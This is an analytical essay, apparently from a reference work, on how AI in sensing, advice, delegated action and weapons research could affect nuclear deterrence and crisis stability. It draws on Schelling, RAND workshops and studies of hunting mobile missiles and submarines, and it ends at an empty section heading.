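# Autonomous AI reasoning in weapons development, cyber operations and deterrence

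## How deterrence works and where AI enters it

Deterrence means preventing an act by convincing the other side that the act would fail or be punished. Governments have always relied on it, but most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists had to think about how two countries with nuclear weapons could quarrel without destroying each other. They had human leaders in mind. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to interpret intelligence and help draw up plans, and general-purpose AI models can carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Strategists have only begun to study whether deterrence holds up when such systems advise leaders or act on their behalf.

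Two fictional neighboring countries, Avala and Brenna, help explain the terms. Both have nuclear weapons. Avala holds a border province that Brenna claims, and Brenna's leaders are thinking of taking it by force.

### Threats, and belief in them

Avala's government can try to stop them by making the seizure look likely to fail. It can lay minefields, install air defenses and station enough troops in the province to prevent Brenna from taking it quickly. Strategists call this deterrence by denial. Under deterrence by punishment, the invasion might well succeed, but Avala threatens to harm Brenna elsewhere in response, for example with sanctions or missile strikes on its ports. Most governments mix the two. Denial is usually more credible, since Brenna can count the troops by satellite. Punishment depends on what Avala's leaders would choose to do after losing the province, when retaliation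 could no longer save it.

That is the problem of credibility, which is how far the target of a threat believes the other side would carry it out. McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, gave the standard account in his speech *Mutual Deterrence*. He argued that a potential attacker must believe that the defender can retaliate and that its will to do so is unwavering. Brenna's leaders will readily believe that Avala would answer the destruction of its capital with nuclear weapons, but they may doubt that Avala would risk losing its own cities over a province. Strategists have tried to make such threats more believable through commitments that are hard to back out of and through brinkmanship, which is coercion by deliberately raising the shared risk that events run out of control.

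### Forces that survive the first blow

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, thought most Western commentators of the late 1950s were badly wrong to believe that peace was more or less automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed a journalist's claim that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. He replied that the bombs would probably never arrive. He estimated that even if the bombers were kept in very strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have a chance on the order of one in a million of surviving the attack directed at it.

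He argued that deterrence depends on second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive an attack and could still retaliate. Such a force has to clear six hurdles. Avala must be able to afford its force and run it for years without accidents or false alarms. The weapons must survive Brenna's attack. Somebody must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles need the range to reach Brenna, they have to get past its defenses, and they have to destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. Brenna's planners have time to study all six and pick the one where Avala is weakest. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's weapons and command system rather than its cities, so that few weapons survive or the order to use them never goes out.

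By 1967 McNamara thought the United States was comfortably capable of "assured destruction", which he defined as the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and by his figures 400 of them would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. When both rivals have this ability, a condition called mutual assured destruction, neither government can save its own country by attacking first.

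### Stability in a crisis and over the years

Suppose instead that Avala keeps its missiles above ground at a few known sites. During a standoff over the province, its leaders know that Brenna could destroy the missiles in a morning, so they are tempted to fire before they lose them. Brenna's leaders know this, which gives them a reason to strike even sooner. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described this as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It could drive either government to a preemptive strike, one made because an attack seems imminent, even if neither wanted a nuclear war. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Analysts at the University of Maryland add that ordinary military preparations can weaken it, because steps that officers consider routine may look to the other side like the start of an attack.

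Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, suggests that such fear is more likely to lead a government to use a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to launch an all-out disarming strike. He also ties crisis stability to arms-race stability, a condition in which neither side gains enough from new weapons to set off a build-up. Both, he argues, concern the same fear of being hit first, but over different timescales. A worried government can fire its weapons or raise their alert level within minutes or days, move existing weapons over months, and build new ones over years. The United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases in August 1978 after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Nikita Khrushchev's decision to move missiles to Cuba in 1962 seems to have come partly from learning that American officials had examined a plan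 for a first strike the summer before.

Acton criticizes Cold War analysts for modeling what they could count, such as the hardness of missile silos and the accuracy of warheads, and leaving out emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication. He still defends the idea of stability, arguing that nobody sensible ever claimed that vulnerable missiles cause wars by themselves. But the omission matters a good deal for AI, which could change the advice leaders get and how they perceive a rival even if the arsenals stay the same.

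### The people in the theory

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak, Button and colleagues, 2020) points out that until recently, deterrence meant humans trying to dissuade other humans. The ideas above rest on several assumptions about those humans, most of which used to go unstated.

Leaders fear death and loss. Brenna's president has a family, a capital city and a place in history, and Avala's threat deters her because she fears losing them. Leaders also take time to call meetings and ask for second opinions, so a mistaken report may be discovered before anyone acts on it. The assumption that they have this time was in doubt well before AI. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to launch on warning of an incoming attack, though in other scenarios they would have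 days or weeks.

Rivals can also understand leaders' intentions, at least roughly. When Brenna's president recalls an ambassador or moves a division toward the border, Avala's leaders can guess what she means, because they are politicians themselves and have made similar gestures. Leaders can change their minds too, and a threat only works against someone who can still change course.

Real leaders are often less rational than deterrence theory assumes. In 1941, Japan's government went to war with the United States despite knowing that American industry was far stronger than its own. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI system with people as they behave under pressure than with the theory's ideal decision-maker. Scholars disagree about how much of the theory would still hold if AI took on part of the reasoning. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that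 existing theories of deterrence no longer apply. The defense analyst Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute, expects advanced AI to "accelerate and distort" deterrence without abolishing it. Much depends on which task the AI performs and how much of it the AI does alone.

### What AI agents can do alone

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools over many steps to pursue a task. Autonomous strategic reasoning is an AI system's ability to form and revise plans against an opponent that also plans, without step-by-step human direction. This differs from the autonomy of a weapon, though the two are easily confused. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the American National Defense University, defines lethal autonomous weapons as platforms that can select, target and engage an adversary with minimal human input. A drone could meet that definition without any representation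 of how the enemy might respond. A model that works through Brenna's likely answer to each of Avala's moves is reasoning strategically, even if it can only report its analysis.

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, produces the usual measure of how much agents can do without help. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR predicts the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs unattended, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a secondary summary of METR's data, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. METR enlarged its set of tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), but when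 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it still warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Several newer models have no figure at all. These figures somewhat overstate what agents can do. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score, and METR found that agents did worse on messier work. According to Metavert, METR also found that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. None of the tests resembles a standoff with a rival government. But an agent that can often finish more than a day's expert work in cybersecurity without someone directing each step could already do much of what a cyber operation involves, so the question is now a practical one for governments.

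### Four places where AI can enter

The first place AI enters is sensing and analysis, where software is used to sort satellite images, listen for submarines or judge whether a radar track is a missile. This affects the assumptions about time and about reading a rival. Avala's leaders would rely on a program to classify Brenna's troop movements. A good program would give them earlier warning and more time to think, but a wrong classification may lead them to mistake a training exercise for an invasion, with more confidence than they would have had on their own. Shanahan, a retired American general, considers the wide use of software that can find mobile missiles and submarines especially destabilizing, because a government that loses faith in its second-strike capability has more reason to strike early. It might lose that faith even if the software did not work very well. Rehman answers that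 AI could also help the side that hides, by running decoys and feeding false data to the searcher.

AI can also advise leaders by giving assessments or proposing courses of action. Deterrence assumes that leaders weigh the losses themselves and can change their minds, and AI advice could undermine that assumption. An AI adviser would not suffer the losses itself, and people under pressure are prone to automation bias, which means relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. A president may find it harder to challenge a probability on a screen than a general's opinion. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* identifies brittle and opaque recommendations to defense planners as one route to instability. Shanahan adds that leaders may not know they are getting advice shaped by AI. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarize reports for a broader assessment, which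 then reaches the president without a label. Shanahan would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support options for nuclear use.

Delegated action weakens all four assumptions at once. Suppose Avala puts armed, uncrewed boats in the strait beside the province and lets them fire on their own. The boats put no crew at risk and can react within seconds. Brenna's captains cannot tell what a sudden turn means, and a boat may keep closing in after a human commander would have noticed that the other side was trying to withdraw. In a RAND wargame with autonomous systems, reported in 2020, Wong and colleagues found that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation, in which one side acted deliberately but did not intend the escalation the other side saw. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to show resolve, which suggests that people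 will find ways to signal with machines. Because this was one exploratory game, it shows that such things can happen but gives little evidence of how often they would. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation, but they wrote that before today's language models existed.

Weapons research is where AI enters deterrence farthest from any crisis. If AI helps Avala's engineers design a missile or a cyber weapon in one year instead of five, human leaders still make every decision about using it. But Brenna has fewer years to build a defense or negotiate a limit. This is the longest of Acton's timescales, and shortening it puts pressure on arms-race stability. Shanahan lists warhead design among the uses where AI may add value with minimal risk. That seems fair if the worry is a mistaken launch, but it leaves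 open whether faster design would set off a build-up.

### Nuclear command and the authority to act

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is meant to meet Wohlstetter's requirement that somebody make the decision and get the order through. It comprises the sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear forces to act. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* concluded that deterrence requires this control system to survive the attack it is meant to deter. If Brenna could cut Avala's president off from her submarines, keeping the submarines safe would do little to deter Brenna.

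American doctrine divides nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) into five functions, which Shanahan sets out: keeping the forces trained and supplied, planning their use, watching for threats, helping leaders consult and decide, and carrying orders to the forces, including any order to stop. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and Rehman gives an estimate of more than 250 for the whole country. Many more systems outside NC3, such as ordinary intelligence sensors, feed into it or could.

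AI in such a network may only advise, or it may have authority to act. A decision-support system gives assessments or options to a person who keeps the authority to decide. It might identify a radar track as a probable missile for Avala's duty officer and list the president's options. A system with authority to act would launch the interceptors, or in the extreme case the retaliation, without waiting for human approval. The distinction can blur in practice. If a program recommends a launch and the president has three minutes to object, she still has the authority to decide but little chance to use it well.

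In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. That claim was perhaps too strong even then, since he also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, telling the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp described some work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3, but said that the Pentagon was giving nuclear operations lower priority in its AI work than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Shanahan expected AI used in planning and intelligence analysis to influence a nuclear decision without the decision-maker knowing it.

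## What deterrence theory predicts when machines advise or decide

AI advice of that kind would matter most to a leader considering whether to strike first. Schelling (1958) studied that decision in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asking whether the fear of being struck first could drive even two rational governments into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

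### How much fear it takes to strike first

Suppose that Avala would lose 80, on some scale of lives and cities, in a war it starts, 100 in a war where Brenna strikes first, and nothing if there is peace. Striking brings a certain loss of 80, while waiting brings an expected loss of 100 multiplied by the probability that Brenna attacks. The expected loss from waiting is greater only when that probability exceeds 80%, so Avala's leaders should wait if it is lower.

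Schelling gives a general formula that compares two mistakes. If Avala attacks when Brenna had no plan to, it loses 80 for nothing. If it waits when Brenna was about to attack, it loses 100 instead of 80, a difference of 20. The ratio of 80 to 20 gives odds of four to one, which is again a probability of 80%.

Now suppose that AI helps Avala find most of Brenna's missiles before launch, and Avala's loss from striking first falls to 30. (Whether software could do this is a technical question.) The losses from the two mistakes are now 30 and 70, and the threshold drops to 30%. A weaker suspicion would now justify a war, even though neither government has become more aggressive. If AI instead helped Brenna hide its missiles so well that Avala would lose 95 by striking first, the threshold would rise to 95%. At a loss of 100, no amount of suspicion would make an attack worthwhile.

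Schelling found that between fully informed, rational players, fear does not feed on itself as each side worries about the other's worry. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one minus 0.5, and a simultaneous attack zero. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20% on both sides, each allows for it and still prefers to wait. If one side's chance rises above 50%, the outcome changes from waiting to attacking with no gradual climb, because the other side has to pre-empt the attack and the first side, knowing this, attacks too.

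The spiral does appear when people act out of anxiety or rely on a warning system that makes errors. Such a system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and for a given budget, setting it to miss fewer attacks means accepting more false alarms. As Avala's leaders grow worried, they demand less evidence before launching. This makes an accidental launch more likely, so Brenna's leaders demand less evidence too, which worries Avala's leaders further. Depending on the numbers, the process either stabilizes or keeps escalating. Both governments would be safer if they both made their systems less sensitive, but neither wants to do so alone.

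Schelling pointed out that even an innovation offering fewer false alarms for the same chance of catching an attack can leave both sides with more false alarms once each government adjusts its warning system in response. He called such innovations perverse from the two sides' joint point of view. AI warning software could be one, depending on how commanders set it, which is hard to know in advance.

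### Less time to decide

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a magazine article about novels in which nuclear war begins by mistake, Schelling (1960) argued that people decide to start wars and that an accident can only prompt the decision. A meteor on a radar screen is fairly harmless if the officers watching it can wait an hour for better evidence. It becomes dangerous when they think they would lose their missiles by waiting, and more dangerous when they assume that the other side is in the same hurry.

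He therefore distinguished two ways to spend a defense budget. A government can buy faster warning, so that its missiles leave before the enemy's arrive, or it can buy missiles that survive without warning. Both might deter a planned attack equally well. But if a force depends on reacting within fifteen minutes, its leaders face a terrible choice at every alarm. A force that can survive an attack gives them time to check whether the alarm is real, and gives the rival less reason to expect a panicked launch.

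The worry is that AI will put more governments in the first position. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how this could begin in a conventional war. Armies want AI partly to act faster than their opponents can respond. A government facing such an army may fear losing the war, or its leadership, before it has time to think about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt a launch-on-warning policy or authorize local commanders in advance to fire. Hurry also pushes people toward the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1.

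The effect of speed depends on who gains the time. Suppose Brenna's missiles take 20 minutes to arrive and Avala's officers need 8 minutes to confirm a launch, which leaves Avala's president 12 minutes to decide. If software confirms the launch in 2 minutes, she has 18. Horowitz himself points out that recognizing a launch faster could give leaders time for slower thinking. But if Brenna responds by moving its missiles close enough to arrive in 10 minutes, the president has only 8 minutes, 4 fewer than before she bought the software.

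### Rivals who cannot read the machine

Satellites that can count Avala's missiles cannot show how much evidence its software needs before it classifies a radar track as an attack. Schelling saw the same difficulty in the warning systems of the 1950s. He wrote that two governments might agree to make theirs less sensitive, but neither could easily check that the other had done so, because the danger lay largely in how long the other side would wait to be sure. Machine learning makes checking harder, since even the engineers who trained a model may be unable to state the rule it follows. Horowitz notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy a system has. A government whose software misfires may also struggle to persuade a rival that it was an accident.

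A machine's restraint is as hard to interpret as its sudden changes in behavior. If one of Avala's uncrewed boats holds its fire when a patrol from Brenna crosses its bow, the reason might be a cautious policy, a faulty sensor or a situation that its designers never considered. Brenna's admirals can therefore learn little from the encounter about what will happen next time.

But human governments are also hard to read. Schelling observed that a cabinet's decision in a crisis can depend on who is present, which studies are ready and how forcefully particular advisers speak. He concluded that no government has a firm plan for every contingency. It would therefore be unfair to compare an opaque machine with a president whom adversaries could read perfectly.

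Software may also have an advantage over a cabinet because its owner can copy it. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a RAND paper based on three expert workshops, Geist and Lohn (2018) consider a government giving its rival the algorithm that advises it on escalation. If Avala did this, Brenna could run the program and see which actions would lead it to recommend force. Geist and Lohn think this might make miscalculation nearly impossible, but they call the idea highly optimistic. Brenna could use the copy to stop just short of the point where the program would recommend force, or to search for inputs that fool it. Brenna would also need to know that its copy matched the version in Avala's command center and that Avala's president would follow the advice.

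### Threats that nobody can call off

Delegating retaliation to a machine could solve the problem of credibility. Avala's president might decide against retaliating once the province was lost, but she could not back down if a machine retaliated automatically. Schelling illustrated the value of such commitments with the American troops in Europe. Their acknowledged purpose was to convince Soviet leaders that a war there would involve the United States whether it wanted to be involved or not.

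Arranging certain retaliation is frightening, however, and Schelling was more interested in brinkmanship, where the threat leaves something to chance. He pictured the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper further down. Both rivals stand on it roped together, and neither knows exactly where they will slip. In his account, brinkmanship works because nobody has full control, so he saw no point in keeping an enemy guessing about a choice that remained entirely one's own.

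Schelling's purest example is an automatic device, a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Once a government starts the box, it cannot stop it, and the box runs until the rival gives in. The risk per spin has to be small because the danger of war begins as soon as the box starts, whereas an excessive threat in ordinary deterrence does no harm as long as nobody triggers it. At a risk of 1% per week, a figure Schelling uses elsewhere in the chapter, the chance of war would be about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. In a footnote, he adds that a more automatic device may be safer, since a rival has less reason to prolong the crisis in the hope that the device's owner will lose his nerve.

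An AI system would be a poor substitute for Schelling's black box, which has odds that both sides know and stops when the rival complies. Nobody could state the odds that an AI system controlling Avala's missiles would fire on a given day, because they would depend on events that its designers had not foreseen. The system would also have to recognize compliance, and it might classify a disorderly withdrawal of Brenna's troops from the province as a fresh advance. A machine can make a threat more credible, a claim that researchers have since tested on people, but the rival could not know its risk of attack or be sure that complying would end it.

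Geist and Lohn argue that overwhelming automatic retaliation is the best deterrent to an attack out of the blue, because the attacker can count on it, but a "recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both governments are moving forces to send signals. They also think it was never a logical answer to the harder problems of nuclear strategy, such as making a rival give something up. Late in the Cold War, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system but reportedly chose Perimeter, which kept people in the decision chain.

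Governments could still hand the decision to fight to machines, though in less dramatic ways. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, expect that automated self-defense could effectively delegate the start of a war to a machine, for example when autonomous vehicles from two navies react to each other or when software responds to a cyberattack. This could happen without anyone intending it as a threat. Schelling noted that a risk of accidental war can restrain an opponent even when the government creating the risk is unaware of it. But this would be an odd form of deterrence, because a government that does not know it is making a threat cannot offer to withdraw it.

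### The case that AI would steady a crisis

Horowitz points out that tired, angry and undertrained people make errors in war that kill people, and that algorithms might do better at some tasks. Participants in RAND's workshops expected AI systems to eventually make fewer errors than people doing the same work, though they would still make some. Geist and Lohn add that more reliable warning could ease an old contradiction. Governments have to promise retaliation, which encourages them to launch while an attack is still under way, but that policy makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

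The benefit of better warning depends on the threshold for striking. Suppose that on any day of the standoff the chance of an attack by Brenna is 1 in 1,000. Avala's old warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9%, because quiet days are so much more common. New software cuts false alarms to one quiet day in 1,000, so an alarm is right about half the time. If Avala's threshold is 80%, its leaders should wait whichever system reports an attack. If the threshold is 30%, they would ignore an alarm from the old system but act on one from the new system, and about half the time they would start a war by mistake. Real officers would look for other evidence first if they had time, but the example shows why better warning should be combined with secure forces.

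AI might also help governments judge each other's intentions. Geist and Lohn describe a sequence in which better intelligence makes it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Allies then need less reassurance, a country such as the United States can manage with a smaller arsenal, and its rivals feel less threatened. They say this works only if the rivals have equally good intelligence and benign intentions, and if officials' confidence in the analysis is justified. These conditions are demanding, and rivals with benign intentions least need to be deterred. A bolder government might use the same analysis to work out how far it could go. Geist and Lohn warn that an aggressor who believed it could predict escalation might take risks that uncertainty would have discouraged.

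A more modest proposal is to use AI to explore what could happen. Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defense institute RUSI, that AI's most stabilizing contribution may be to lay out many possible paths of escalation so that leaders can see where events tend to run out of control. He thinks strategic disasters come less from pure irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go. Human leaders would still make every decision. The benefit seems plausible if they study the range of outcomes before a crisis, but during a crisis a busy president may want to know only which path the AI rated best.

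Horowitz replies most directly to the pessimists, arguing that many of their scenarios require armed forces to behave strangely. Commanders want equipment that works, and the American military already hesitates over AI because it is hard to test thoroughly. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, so they have little reason to hand it to an algorithm. The known dangers of AI could therefore make governments more careful about where they use it. Similarly, he argues that most governments would avoid putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines and bombers if they thought it meant losing control of them. He grants that Russia, which has pursued such a weapon, is "a large caveat."

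Horowitz handled policy on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, so he knows how reluctant it can be. His argument is weaker for governments with more to fear. He expects countries that doubt their forces would survive an attack to be more tempted by automation, and names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Autocrats who distrust their own officers may also want fewer people involved in a launch. If he is right, governments will be most cautious where a crisis is already fairly safe.

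### How the RAND workshops reached both answers

The same theory can support either side, as RAND found at three workshops in May and June 2017, where nuclear specialists and AI researchers discussed the world of 2040. The workshops had 16, 19 and 15 participants. Geist and Lohn sorted the views they heard into three camps, which differed mainly over how well AI would work.

One group, labelled Complacents, expected AI to fall short because it would have too little data and would struggle to tell real missiles from decoys. They thought advising on nuclear escalation was so broad a task that any computer able to do it better than people could do everything better. They therefore expected the nuclear balance to change little. Another group, labelled Alarmists, thought AI might well become good enough to expose a rival's forces, and that even an unfounded fear of this might lead a government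 to strike early or build more missiles. They also feared that leaders would rely on AI before it was ready.

The third camp, the Subversionists, expected AI to remain easy to fool. Researchers had shown that changing an image in ways too small for a person to see could make a program misidentify it. Avala can feel safer if it can deceive the software used to find its missiles, but if Brenna believes it can deceive Avala's warning software, it may think that a surprise attack would succeed.

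Expertise seems to have influenced these judgments. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group that included a prominent expert on generating fake data disagreed, because it thought the hiding side could always deceive the AI. Geist and Lohn caution that the engineers who attended were probably more concerned about safety than most of their profession, so the Complacents may have been underrepresented. The participants also made their forecasts before today's language models existed. Their conclusions are better evidence of where informed people disagreed than of how likely any outcome is.

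The participants did agree that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. Horowitz includes a similar idea in a three-stage model. At first people trust a new technology more than it deserves, and automation bias is at its worst. After some disappointments they trust it too little, even as it improves, and may disregard a program that has correctly identified a false alarm. Trust matches performance only later. Both camps could therefore be right about the same system at different times. Horowitz admits that the order is notional and that some technologies skip the early enthusiasm. A little excess distrust might even be useful in missile warning.

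Horowitz thinks the most important condition is how confident governments are in their second-strike forces. The threshold example supports him. Mistaken advice must be very persuasive to start a war if striking first would hurt Avala nearly as much as absorbing an attack, but only moderately persuasive if striking first would do Avala little harm. Pessimists tend to assume that AI will weaken second-strike forces and that frightened leaders will hurry, while optimists tend to assume that the forces will survive and that leaders will use any extra minutes to think.

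Deduction cannot show which assumptions are right. Schelling's formula turns losses into a threshold, but someone has to put values on those losses and estimate the chance of attack to compare with the threshold. Both depend on how well sensors work, what officials believe about them and how those officials behave when frightened. Horowitz acknowledges that armed forces have barely begun to bring modern AI into nuclear systems, so there is no record to check the arguments against. Geist and Lohn note that an AI adviser would have no real nuclear exchange to learn from, and that human strategists have never had one either.

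## Whether AI could expose nuclear forces to a disarming strike

How confident a government can be in its second-strike forces depends partly on engineering, and analysts have tried to quantify it. If Brenna could destroy nearly all of Avala's nuclear weapons before Avala used them, Brenna would be more willing to strike first.

In *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), the political scientist Daryl Press gives three reasons why a disarming strike has been so difficult. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide. They are so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic for the attacker. And the missiles that carry them usually get past defenses.

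Governments protect nuclear missiles by putting them in hardened silos, moving them on trucks, hiding them under water or camouflage, or building so many that an attacker cannot destroy them all. To carry out a disarming strike, the attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher and track it until a weapon can reach it. That weapon has to arrive before the launcher moves or fires, and the attacker's missile defenses have to stop any surviving missiles that are fired back.

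The chances of success at each step multiply. If detection, identification, tracking and the strike each work 90% of the time, Brenna destroys a given launcher only 66% of the time. Software that raised identification to 99% while the other steps stayed at 90% would lift the total to 72%.

### Silos and accuracy

A silo cannot move, so its survival depends mainly on how close a warhead lands. Press calculates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had about a 79% chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96% chance today. In an attack on 100 silos, the expected number of survivors falls from 21 to 4. Planners used to stop at two warheads per silo because one explosion could wreck the warheads arriving behind it. Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. By his figures, a third warhead would leave an average of less than one silo in 100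 intact, provided the warheads failed independently.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller weapons. The radius of destruction grows with the cube root of a warhead's yield, so halving the miss distance allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Press expects that conventional weapons will be able to destroy some of these targets, which would kill fewer civilians and might make leaders less reluctant to strike. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from better gyroscopes, accelerometers and other guidance equipment rather than from AI. But Geist and Lohn point out that greater accuracy led nuclear powers to put weapons on trucks and submarines, which an attacker has to find first.

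### Hunting mobile missiles

During the search for Iraq's Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War, an expert said in the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the United States was known to have only one radar satellite that could see through cloud, and that it passed over every couple of days. The launchers had plenty of time to move between passes.

Armed forces now collect far more data, and AI could help them examine it. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI was unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy still said in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that finding mobile launchers is a task that suits AI. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures for training an AI program. The Foreign Policy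 Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that launchers travel with guards who need their own vehicles, that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew, and that all these people have to communicate. An adversary could monitor their messages and follow the vehicles with drones, satellites or hacked security cameras.

Brenna then has to hit a launcher that may already have left. If Brenna's missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and Avala's truck drives at 40 kilometers an hour, the truck could be anywhere within about 13 kilometers, an area of about 560 square kilometers. Driving twice as fast would quadruple that area, although roads and terrain would reduce it. Brenna could in principle keep watching the truck and correct the missile's aim in flight. But Press reports that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend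 on outside signals, partly because an enemy might use those signals to corrupt the weapon.

*Hide and Seek*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimates that tracking mobile launchers continuously would take 50 or more radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It concludes that cheap countermeasures would probably defeat the satellites anyway. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, decoy vehicles and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. If Avala had 50 launchers and 200 decoys, and Brenna's software classified 95% of each correctly, the software would still mistake two or three launchers for decoys.

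An attacker with enough warheads may be able to destroy mobile missiles without tracking every launcher, by bombarding whole areas where launchers might be. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers persistently, but still thought they might not survive a nuclear attack because the American arsenal was so large. AI that narrows down where launchers might be would reduce the number of warheads required. This makes mobile missiles less secure for a country with few launchers and little territory, especially if its rival has a big arsenal.

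### Searching the ocean

Radar is of little use under water, so navies mostly listen for submarines. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) describes how hard submarines have become to hear. Nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide, as a British and a French one did in the Atlantic in 2009. A searcher can also send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but the pulses generally reveal the searcher from much farther away than it can detect anything.

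Searching a large, noisy area requires thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine. At a million decisions an hour, a program that wrongly reports a submarine once in 100,000 tries would produce ten false contacts an hour. As with missile warning, making the program less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real targets. Stefanick found that neural networks can outperform older methods when engineers have enough data to train them. In published studies, however, their performance still falls when the signal is weak relative to the background noise.

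He works through an example in which ten American attack submarines hunt five missile submarines, with numbers meant to fit either Russia or China. The missile submarines patrol 3 million square kilometers. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometers an hour and detects every missile submarine within 10 kilometers. He assumes that the attack submarines have no false alarms, meet no resistance and know which fifth of the area each missile submarine is in. If the missile submarines stayed still, finding them all would take up to 63 days. But they can move into water that has already been searched, so a 95% chance of finding any particular one takes about 180 days. The chance of having found all five is about 10% after 60 days and 77% after 180 days.

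These results depend heavily on detection range, which a breakthrough in sensing would increase. On Stefanick's assumptions, hunters would need about 290 days to have a 95% chance of finding all five submarines. Ten times the range would cut that to about 29 days, but to have the same chance in one day, they would have to search almost 290 times as fast. They would also have to keep following the first submarines they found while they looked for the rest.

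Winter-Levy describes how AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites that look for a submarine's wake. Stefanick agrees that pooling raw data before deciding what counts as a contact makes weak targets easier to find, but this requires sending much more data over communication links, which an enemy can jam. Magnetic disturbances are detectable only at short range, and he found no available evidence that satellites can reliably track submarines moving slowly at great depth. Underwater drones that took turns following a submarine would need to signal to one another, and Stefanick considers 10 kilometers a generous range for secret signaling. Covering 10 million square kilometers of open ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones.

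Stefanick expects new technology to help the hiding side more, particularly near its own coast. Avala can leave sensors on its seabed for years and train AI on everything they record, while Brenna has to bring its equipment into hostile water. An intruder searching for Avala's submarines also risks being detected by these sensors. If the sensors detect intruders at twice the rate that intruders find submarines, Avala has a two-thirds chance of detecting the intruder first. A missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past the sensors, a tactic known as delousing.

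The Cold War is a reason for caution about assuming submarines are safe. Press writes that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine, and that Soviet leaders often did not know how the undersea contest stood. He calls submarines "fail-deadly" because a rival's breakthrough could make a country's safest weapons its most vulnerable without any visible sign. Winter-Levy maintains that the American advantage was never enough for a complete disarming strike. Soviet submarines were also noisier and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. Cote (2019) similarly argues that a submarine's vulnerability depends on whose it is, who is hunting it and where. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its old advantage in sound detection over Russia and China. He calls American submarines at sea essentially invulnerable now, and probably for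 the next 20 years.

### Ten submarines

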